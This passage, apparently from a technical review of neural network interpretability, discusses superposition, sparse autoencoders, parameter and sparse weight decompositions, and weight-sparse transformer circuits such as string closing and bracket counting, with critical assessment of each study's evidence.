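Disrupting the groups gave less specific results. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues divided the layers into 96 smaller groups and added noise to the 10% of groups in the last four layers that were best at four tasks combined. Accuracy fell to about chance. Disrupting more than 6% of the groups did more damage than disrupting the same number of individually selected neurons, which they interpret as a sign that neurons in a group cooperate.

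However, the damage extended to five tasks the researchers had not used to choose the groups. The groups were clearly important, but perhaps for processing language in general. To show that groups have distinct functions, one would have to find that disrupting a group impairs one ability and leaves others intact. Csordás and colleagues ran this kind of test on small arithmetic networks, using masks over weights.

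The ranking of groups by function settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Averages over many neurons are steadier than single neurons, but random groups also settled more slowly than these groups did. This suggests that a rough division of the layer forms early and individual neurons change roles within it. However, the researchers derived the groups from the finished model, so the experiment could not detect groups that formed early and later dissolved.

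### A neuron that is active on 1% of tokens

These studies measure how well a neuron detects one thing at a time, which can make a neuron with several roles look like a specialist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Suppose such a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, divided as follows:

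| Cause | Share of all tokens | Share of the neuron's activity |
|---|---|---|
| City names | 0.4% | 40% |
| Dates | 0.3% | 30% |
| Program code | 0.2% | 20% |
| Personal names | 0.1% | 10% |

A neuron can be silent on 99% of tokens, and yet our best guess about why it fires can be wrong more often than right. If we tested it on sentences about cities and on recipes, it could look like an excellent city detector, and a second test with dates could make it look like a date detector. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that some neurons ranked highly for both facts and tasks, and that this happened far more often in trained networks than in untrained ones.

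Sparse activity makes this sharing easier. The neuron fires on roughly 10,000 tokens in a million, but if its four causes occur independently, two of them coincide on only about 35. The rest of the network can identify the cause from other neurons, and confusion is rare. This is why superposition works best for features that seldom occur. We would therefore expect a low firing rate both from a specialist and from a neuron that several rare features share.

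*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of sharing, in which a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons learned to imitate a sparse layer with 8,192. The dense layer has only one neuron for every eight in the sparse layer, so it cannot copy them one by one. Its normalised squared error was 0.078, which shows that a narrow layer can closely approximate the sparse layer's output, but not how its neurons divide the computation.

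To find out what a neuron does, researchers need to look at all the tokens that activate it, even weakly, and then test what its output changes.

### Circuits made of single neurons

Many researchers regard neurons as too ambiguous to be useful parts of a circuit, so they often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a separately trained network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Arora and colleagues challenged the preference for SAEs by comparing circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features.

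Their main task used pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which require "are" and "is". The measure $m$ was the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. For each neuron $v$, they estimated its effect as

$$(v(x) - v(x'))\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are its activations on the two sentences. A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between the sentences and that difference affects the verb.

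Ordinary gradients can mislead because the model is strongly nonlinear. So they calculated gradients in a simplified copy of the model, with the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of each SiLU gate frozen at their values for the current input. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and tested them as a circuit in the original model, using mean ablation.

This is how they found the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned in the first section, out of roughly 460,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of SAE features needed about as many units. With integrated gradients, an older scoring method, neuron circuits had been somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits, so neurons' reputation for being hard to use came partly from how researchers searched for circuits.

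The definition of a neuron mattered even more. Earlier studies often treated the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream as neurons. With integrated gradients, circuits made of these entries were about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons inside the layer. This fits the earlier point that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, unlike the neurons inside a layer.

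The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two different tokens as two nodes, and it leaves out attention heads. Mean ablation preserves whatever a neuron contributes equally to every sentence, so the circuit accounts for the choice between a singular and a plural verb, but not for the model's ability to produce a verb there at all. Small circuits also don't show that their neurons have only one purpose, because a neuron's other triggers may never occur in these short sentences.

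A circuit with few neurons can have dense connections. When Arora and colleagues searched for the important links among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed around 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. These links are estimated influences that can pass through the residual stream, so they are not comparable to the nonzero weights Gao and colleagues counted in weight-sparse models.

In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six clusters with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster, for example, made the model name another state's capital.

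Changing the activation of one neuron, described as responding to "is" in references to state capitals, could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the dataset's 50 questions. This is strong evidence for the neuron's role in this task. The evidence for the account of the whole circuit is weaker, because that account covers fewer than a tenth of the neurons found, and the researchers chose those neurons partly because they were interpretable.

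### How many earlier units a neuron depends on

Through the residual stream, a neuron in a late layer can receive input from every earlier neuron and attention head. Knittel and Pfister asked how many of these inputs matter. They scored the influence of an earlier unit $s$ on neuron $i$ as

$$R_{s \to i} = (w_i \cdot u_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c_s)$$

Here $w_i$ contains the neuron's input weights, $u_s$ is the vector that the earlier unit adds to the residual stream, and $c_s$ is that unit's activation after normalisation. The score closely resembles the square of Wanda's pruning score, except that it combines the weights at both ends of a path through the stream and excludes any constant part of the input. Like Wanda's score, it does not account for correlations between inputs.

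For each neuron, they kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the direct contributions of the others with their averages. They measured success by the probability that the predicted value is higher on a token where the neuron is actually active than on one where it is not. Guessing gives 0.5. Keeping the top 5% of units gave more than 0.9 in most layers, whereas keeping a random 25% gave 0.70 to 0.86 in the middle layers.

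So the dependencies are selective, but 5% is still a lot of inputs. A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 earlier neurons and attention dimensions as possible inputs, so 5% is about 2,150. Fewer matter on any particular token because most of the neurons are inactive, but a general explanation of the neuron's behaviour would have to cover all of these inputs.

The success measure is also lenient for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, a score of 0.9 means that on average an active token still ranks below 990 inactive ones.

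A stricter test applied the selections to every neuron in the model at once, so errors could accumulate across layers. Keeping the selected 75% of inputs barely changed perplexity, while removing a random 25% noticeably worsened it. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron was no longer much better than keeping the same high-variance units for all neurons when the share of inputs kept reached 5–10% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones, and 15–25% in Qwen2.5. The sparse inputs found for individual neurons are therefore too sparse to preserve the whole model's computation as well as they preserve each neuron's.

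The selected inputs came disproportionately from the layers just before the neuron, and neurons in the first layer depended mostly on the current token. Knittel and Pfister acknowledge that the experiments show these inputs are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. If several earlier units carry the same information, a different selection could work as well.

### Which features survive pruning

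If a model's knowledge is spread over neurons that serve several features, removing weights might damage some features more than others. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) investigated this in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B without retraining them, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of the dense and pruned versions. They counted a feature of the dense model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

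Features that were seldom active survived much more often than common ones:

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

The same trend was strong in 15 of 17 comparisons. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because they depend on weights that many features share, while rare features use more specialised weights. They see pruning as a kind of selection that preserves specialised information.

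This conclusion has a serious problem, because a pruned model can hardly resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds, yet at low sparsity, 50% to 80% matched between a dense model and its pruned version.

They take the gap as proof that the matches reflect real effects of pruning. But the comparisons between dense and pruned models used the same seed as their reference, so the two SAEs probably started from the same random values. Rarely active features receive fewer updates during training, so they may stay closer to those values and match whether or not pruning preserved anything. They did not test this explanation.

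The share of features that survive pruning is also a poor indicator of whether the model still works. At 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved 67% of the features in Gemma 3, compared with 52% for magnitude pruning, but it raised perplexity from 64 to 822, compared with 333 for magnitude pruning. At 50% sparsity, an SAE trained on the dense model could still reconstruct nearly all the variation in the Wanda-pruned model's activations, even though perplexity had reached about 34,000.

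Borobia and colleagues also ablated single features to see whether the surviving ones mattered more to the model's output. The effects of ablating the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features differed by at most 1.2%. They conclude that survival does not predict importance, but the test may not have been able to detect a difference. They replaced the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, which in Gemma 3 missed about 37% of the variance. If they compared the result with the untouched model, this error could easily have hidden the effect of removing one feature, especially one that was inactive in most of the 64 test prompts.

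The survival of rare features is therefore weak evidence that pruning spares specialised knowledge. A useful control would be to train two SAEs on the unpruned model from the same starting values but on different text. If rare features still matched between the two SAEs far more often than common ones, the pattern would come from the SAEs and not from pruning.

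## Why the same network can look sparse or dense

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe a model's activations in new coordinates. A change of coordinates can create or remove zeros without changing the function the network computes. Whether a network counts as sparse therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe it.

### A rotation that removes every zero

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and no nonlinear function between its weight matrices:

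$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

It triples the first input and doubles the second. Half of the possible connections are missing, and the weight graph falls into two separate parts. Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and let the next matrix undo the rotation:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2R^\top = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

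Because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix, $W_2R^\top RW_1$ equals $W_2W_1$, so each input still produces the same output. But all four zero weights are gone, and every unit now connects to every unit in the next layer. For the input (1, 0), the hidden activations also change from (3, 0) to (2.12, 2.12).

A nonlinear function between the matrices rules this out. If the hidden units use ReLU, the original network turns the input (0, 1) into (0, 2). In the rotated version, the hidden sums are −0.71 and 0.71, ReLU turns the negative one into zero, and the output is (0.5, 1). We can generally only reorder the neurons or rescale each by a positive number without changing the network's output, and neither changes how many weights are zero.

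### Which axes a transformer fixes

A transformer contains both kinds of layer, so some of its axes are arbitrary and others are not:

| Part of the model | Changes of axes that leave its output the same |
|---|---|
| Value and output channels within a head | Any invertible mixture |
| Query and key channels within a head | Any invertible mixture, or much less with rotary positions |
| Residual stream | Rotation, with adjustments for normalisation |
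| MLP neurons | Reordering and, with ReLU, positive rescaling |

A head's score for two tokens with stream vectors $h_t$ and $h_u$ is $h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_u$, up to a constant factor. If we multiply $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by the transpose of $M^{-1}$, the two changes cancel. The model uses only the combined score, never a single query or key channel on its own.

Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys according to the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write the combined matrix as $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$. Because $R_\tau$ rotates the channels in pairs, each at its own speed, we can no longer mix channels from different pairs without changing this matrix. We can still rotate each pair, which is enough to make a zero weight nonzero.

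The value and output channels have no such restriction. A head adds $W_O \sum_j A_j W_V h_j$ to the stream. Each attention weight $A_j$ is a single number, so $M$ and $M^{-1}$ still cancel when we insert them on either side of it. Mixing channels across heads would change the output, because each head has its own attention weights.

Nearly every weight matrix in a transformer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Although an MLP neuron is a fixed unit, each of its input weights connects it to an axis of the stream that is arbitrary in a densely trained model, so a single zero among those weights means little. Training that forces most weights to be zero makes the choice of axes matter, because rotating the stream would fill in the zeros.

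Zeros can be meaningful in a densely trained network where the axes at both ends are fixed, as with the weights between neurons in a plain MLP, the activation of a ReLU neuron or the attention between two tokens. Researchers can also use quantities that don't depend on the residual stream's axes, such as Knittel and Pfister's influence score, which stays the same under any rotation of those axes.

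### The superposition argument

If the superposition hypothesis is right, even neurons with fixed axes can have several meanings. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation vector as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, the number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero.

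Two neurons can hold three features this way if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, measuring $x$ along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are active, the result after ReLU is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features at half their strength. The layer behaves like one with three neurons as long as features are rarely active together.

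Some researchers extend this idea to the whole network and regard a dense network as an approximation of a larger, sparse one. That argument needs four claims:

1. Activations are sums of a few feature directions.
2. There are more features than neurons.
3. The network can compute with the features while they overlap.
4. A particular larger, sparse network describes what the dense one does.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates sums of features with the word "tie". The word's vector combines several basic directions, and the most important ones lie close to words about clothing and about competition records. But a single vector for an ambiguous word has to cover all its uses, so the mixture may tell us more about the word than about networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues,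 2025) suggests that text may already have this structure before a network processes it.

A network can represent many more features than it has neurons because random directions in a high-dimensional space overlap very little. In $n$ dimensions, two such directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. If 20 features are active at full strength, measuring an absent one gives an error of about $\sqrt{20/768} = 0.16$, far below the reading of 1 for an active feature.

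It is harder to tell whether trained networks use this room. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates from SAE activations how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without loss, and defines superposition as having fewer neurons than that. The estimate depends on the quality of the SAE. The paper also tested the prediction that training a network to resist deliberately misleading inputs would always reduce superposition, but the effect depended on how demanding the task was for the network's size. Heap and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can also occur in a random network, so such neurons are weak evidence of superposition by themselves.

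The evidence about computation comes mostly from one toy model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) included a network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) attributes the network's success to a quirk of the design, which mixed other inputs into the target values. Without this mixing, the network did no better than a simple baseline that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest.

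However, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a version trained with a different loss does use superposition. An $L^4$ loss raises errors to the fourth power, so ignoring half the functions gives a higher loss than making small errors on all of them. The network computed each function with a sparse combination of neurons, much as an earlier theory had proposed. The match is only suggestive, because the theory concerns logical operations. Nobody knows whether deeper networks do the same. So a network can probably compute in superposition, but the loss and the data determine whether it does.

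The claim about a larger sparse network has the least direct support. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons to reduce interference between features and improve performance. Models that Gao and colleagues trained with sparse weights had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of comparable dense models. Both results fit the claim, but a network trained under different constraints may learn a different solution. Even a sparse network that closely matched a dense one would not prove the claim, because many other sparse networks might match it equally well.

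### Searching for better coordinates after training

If the hypothesis is right, a suitable change of coordinates should make a dense network look sparse. An SAE looks for such coordinates in the activations. It computes feature strengths $z = f(W_{\text{enc}}x + b)$, where $f$ sets most of them to zero, and rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$, usually with a constant added. The standard training loss is

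$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Transcoders have a similar structure but predict an MLP's output from its input.

Bushnaq and colleagues object that these methods replace the original network with one of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the features to the original weights. Parameter decomposition, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead writes all of the original network's parameters as a sum of components, only a few of which should matter on any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the approach more practical, though still mainly for toy models.

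The latest version, VPD, splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network predicts how important each piece is for each token. The model's output should stay the same when the unimportant pieces are partly or completely removed, in any combination. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

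Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. By this measure the dense model is about 98% sparse, but the sparse description is far from exact. Keeping only the pieces with a predicted importance above zero raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

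Most of the pieces in the attention layer examined were spread over several heads. One query piece and one key piece together directed attention to recent tokens, and removing their interaction weakened this attention in several heads. Someone counting important heads could therefore mistake a single mechanism for several, or parts of different mechanisms for one.

### Factoring a matrix into two sparse ones

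Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a more direct route. Their method, SWD, replaces a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Here a layer maps its input, a row vector $h$, to $hW$. The factorisation $W = AB$ splits this computation into intermediate units. Unit $i$ computes $z_i = hA_{:,i}$ from the inputs with nonzero entries in column $i$ of $A$, then adds $z_i B_{i,:}$ to the output, which affects only the outputs with nonzero entries in row $i$ of $B$. Each nonzero entry in $A$ or $B$ counts as an edge. Ablating a unit changes only its own term in the sum $\sum_i z_i B_{i,:}$.

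The researcher sets a budget $K$ for the total number of nonzero entries, and the method looks for the factors that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

over a sample of real activations. It holds one factor fixed while it adjusts the other, keeps only the largest entries, then switches. Finally, it freezes the positions of the zeros and refines the remaining values of one factor. A variant needs no text at all and simply makes $AB$ as close to $W$ as possible.

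The main test replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small, which maps 3,072 MLP neurons in one layer to the 768 channels of the residual stream. Yan and colleagues compared SWD with transcoders and with a modified version of VPD. They matched the methods by how much each raised the model's prediction loss, allowing a difference of at most 0.001:

| Replacement | Text used to fit it | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
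| SWD, half as many nonzero entries as $W$ | 16,384 tokens | 0.0009 |
| SWD, a quarter as many (not matched) | 16,384 tokens | 0.0083 |
| Transcoder, 3,072 features | 2.05 million tokens | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder, 12,288 features | 2.05 million tokens | 0.0010 |
| Modified VPD | 4.19 million tokens | 0.0009 |

They then searched for circuits in four tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun or continuing a range of years with a larger number. For each task, they ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct answer. Like Arora and colleagues, they tested the top units with mean ablation, both by keeping only those units and by removing only those.

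At matched loss, SWD needed substantially fewer edges than the other methods to reach the same scores on all four tasks. The overall result was the same on three tasks for single matrices from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and from Qwen3.5-27B. The comparison with VPD is less conclusive because the original version never came close enough to GPT-2's loss, and the version that replaced it used a different training objective.

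Part of SWD's advantage comes from how the researchers count edges. With 768 units and half of the original number of nonzero entries, each unit has 1,536 edges on average, which is still 40% of the 3,840 channels it could connect to. A typical transcoder feature connects to all of them. On the year task with zero ablation, the sparser SWD setting needed 12,303 edges to preserve the full preference, while the smaller transcoder needed 184,320. These totals correspond to about 16 SWD units of average size for that setting and 48 fully connected transcoder features. So roughly a factor of 3 comes from needing fewer units and a factor of 5 from having fewer edges per unit, which the limit on nonzero entries guarantees.

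Yan and colleagues tested whether splitting a matrix into units is enough to produce small circuits by trying two exact factorisations with dense factors. One used the singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. The other applied the rotation from the start of this section to a real matrix, setting $B = Q$ and $A = WQ^\top$ for a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), so that $AB = W$.

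Both dense versions needed more edges than SWD, again partly because of how edges are counted. The number of units is a fairer comparison. The dense versions were competitive on one task and at some easy thresholds on another, but SWD mostly needed fewer units elsewhere. Sparse factors therefore seem to give somewhat better units than an arbitrary rotation, though the advantage is smaller and less consistent than it looks from the edge counts.

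The advantage was also less clear when the methods replaced a whole MLP. SWD often needed fewer edges for the ablation test, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of unit counts and preserved behaviour. A high score for a circuit in one matrix can be misleading because the rest of the model still works normally. In the version fitted without text, three units preserved 96% of the model's preference on a task about completing code documentation, but this may only mean that the matrix contributes little to that task.

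When SWD replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the errors accumulated and the loss rose to 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values, with the zeros fixed, lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained with sparse weights and a similar number of nonzero entries. This further training used less than 1% as much text as training the sparse model, but SWD started from a model that was already trained.

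Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units are not unique and can depend on the objective, the text, the starting point and the budget. SWD used no more units than the smaller dimension of the matrix, so these tests don't show whether the model contains more features than dimensions. The units read from neurons, whose axes are fixed, but write to the residual stream, whose axes can be rotated. After a rotation, the same units would write to nearly every channel.

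### Sparsity that comes from the method

These methods all either reward or impose sparsity, so they could produce a sparse structure whatever the network does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises this problem for parameter decomposition and avoids it by studying models whose weights are already sparse.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce a sparse and fairly accurate description that consists mostly of the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

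They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping important parts random or close to random. These scored 0.87 for how well automatic explanations fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and did about as well at changing specific facts in the model. One of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because its directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated target, which is far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions.

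Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead. On Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, SAEs often scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones. Some of the sparsity the SAEs found could come from the text itself, since most words are rare and a random network can pass this sparsity on. However, in trained models the features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

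A measure of how features depend on each other better separates trained models from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on both sides of an MLP and rewards them when each output feature depends on few input features. These dependencies were always substantially sparser in trained language models than in random ones, even for ordinary SAEs, and rewarding sparsity helped more in the trained models. So some of the sparsity must come from what the models learned.

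VPD's main safeguard is the requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. Without it, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every input, each producing the right output on that input alone. Such a lookup table would look extremely sparse but reveal nothing about the model. With the requirement, the pieces made for other inputs may remain partly or fully active, which would spoil the output.

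A test of capacity suggests that the safeguard partly works. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of available pieces, it used 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time. The number of features in transcoders grew roughly in line with the space available, so it depends largely on how much space the researcher chooses to provide. But some pieces that VPD labels unimportant can evidently matter a great deal together. A search for harmful combinations of these pieces made the model's predictions diverge from the original by 0.83 (KL divergence) after 20 steps and by 40 after 320 steps.

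In SWD, the researcher chooses the number of zeros, so that number is not a finding. How little the loss rises and how few units a task needs could be informative. The dense factorisations are a useful control for the number of units, but Yan and colleagues report no test on an untrained model. Factoring an untrained model's matrices with the same budget would show whether training makes a model's matrices easier to approximate with sparse factors. Rotating a trained model's residual stream and factoring its matrices again would show how much the result depends on the choice of axes, which the model's function does not determine.

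## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

Limiting the number of nonzero weights during training removes much of this freedom, because the model must use axes that need few connections. Researchers can then examine the model's own neurons and channels without first searching for better coordinates.

A network with few weights can still be hard to read. In an early experiment, researchers used the lottery ticket procedure to prune a small digit classifier to 539 weights, 2% of the original number, and drew every remaining calculation as a graph. The graph had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges and was still too tangled to follow. They then pruned only the later layers. This second network kept 95% of its weights but was easier to understand, because the weights from the pixels to a first-layer neuron can be displayed as an image, and few connections remained after that layer. Its graph showed,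 for example, that the score for the digit 2 was constant, so the network answered "2" only when the scores for all the other digits were below that constant.

### Training under a limit on weights

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the idea to language models in a paper that they released in November 2025 and presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, most of them with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. Each training step has two parts:

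1. Update all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed number of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix can keep only two of its four weights, which are currently 0.50, 0.03, 0 and 0. An update changes them to 0.49, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01. The matrix keeps the two largest, 0.49 and 0.04, so the third connection replaces the second. A missing connection can therefore return at any step, as in the dynamic methods described earlier.

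Training starts with dense matrices, and the number of nonzero weights allowed in each one falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the most extreme cases, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights so that none loses all its connections. Gao and colleagues suspect that this minimum preserves some irrelevant neurons.

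Spreading a concept over many channels of the residual stream uses more of the limited number of nonzero weights. If one neuron writes a concept to a single channel and three later neurons read it, the model needs four nonzero weights. Spreading the same concept over 50 channels takes 200: 50 to write it and 150 to read it. A dense model has no such limit, so nothing in its training discourages superposition.

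Other design choices support this effect. The models use a variant of LayerNorm that only rescales the channels, because standard LayerNorm first subtracts their average, which would turn a zero into some other number. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at most points in the network. Weight sparsity seems to encourage sparse activations even without this rule, since activations became more concentrated in a few large values as the weights became sparser.

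The models keep one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow every other token. The model adds the row for the current token to its predictions. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights do not have to memorise common pairs of tokens.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. One task is to close a string with the matching quotation mark, and another is to choose between "in" and a colon depending on whether a loop begins with "for" or "while".

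For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while still reaching a fixed level of performance, and they mean-ablated the rest. When sparse and dense models had equal pretraining loss, and so were equally good at predicting code in general, the circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between nodes).

As with Zhang's pruned vision transformers, part of this reduction occurs because the model has few edges overall. Node counts are better evidence that the computation uses fewer parts. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes in an independent replication on children's stories and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third.

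In models with the same total number of weights, zeros included, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, so a wider model can have smaller circuits at the same loss, or a lower loss with circuits of the same size.

Width probably helps because it provides more channels without requiring more connections. Doubling a model's width quadruples the number of entries in each matrix. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has half as many connections on average, and concepts can be spread over twice as many channels. In a narrow model, some concepts must either share channels or be left out.

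Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Making activations sparser at first improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, then worsened it.

The result also depends on the definition of interpretability. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work as a switch with two values, which would make its role easier to describe. Among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights usually did better on this test, although the results were noisy. The sparsest models have the smallest circuits, but the nodes in those circuits may be harder to describe.

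### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit from the first section, with its 12 nodes and 9 edges, is small enough to follow completely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes its four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, records single quotation marks in one channel of the residual stream and double marks in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes the two types.
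3. A head in a later attention layer uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the output of the second neuron to the end of the string.
4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The head's query seems to be the same everywhere, so only the keys determine where it attends. To check this, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant value throughout their general test data. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. Most of the head's contribution therefore remains when the query is constant, even outside the string task.

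Across ordinary code, the channel that receives the copied value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this example because it was unusually clear.

### Counting brackets

A harder task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on how deeply the list is nested. One head spreads its attention over the whole text, averages a signal that marks opening brackets, and writes the result to one channel of the residual stream. A later attention layer uses the size of this average to choose between the two endings.

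An average is an unreliable way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for every other token:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.075 separates the two short lists but gives the wrong answer for the long one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the full model would make this mistake. It closed a very long nested list with only one bracket, and the errors followed the activation of the channel that holds the average. They could also make the model wrongly close a flat list with two brackets by adding a misleading comment to the code.

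The explanation predicted errors on inputs that were not used to find the circuit, which is stronger evidence than if the circuit had only reproduced the right answers. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so those models may use an average too, although any method of tracking brackets could become less accurate over long distances. A more direct test would be to find a channel in a dense model that tracks the average and change it.

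This account simplifies the full circuit. Gao and colleagues explain six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. They leave out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. One attention layer mostly repeats the work of an earlier one, so they removed it from the simplified circuit and strengthened the earlier signal. Replacing the repeated signal with a scaled copy of the original raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed it without a replacement. The two signals are therefore similar enough to treat as one for most purposes.

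Gao and colleagues could explain only part of the circuit for some tasks. In one task, the model must track whether the variable "current" is a set or a string. When the code first defines the variable, a head copies its name onto the token that shows its type. Later, another head uses the name to retrieve the type. These two steps account for seven attention channels with 100 connections, but the whole circuit does not separate into a few parts with clear individual meanings.

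### When a single weight matters

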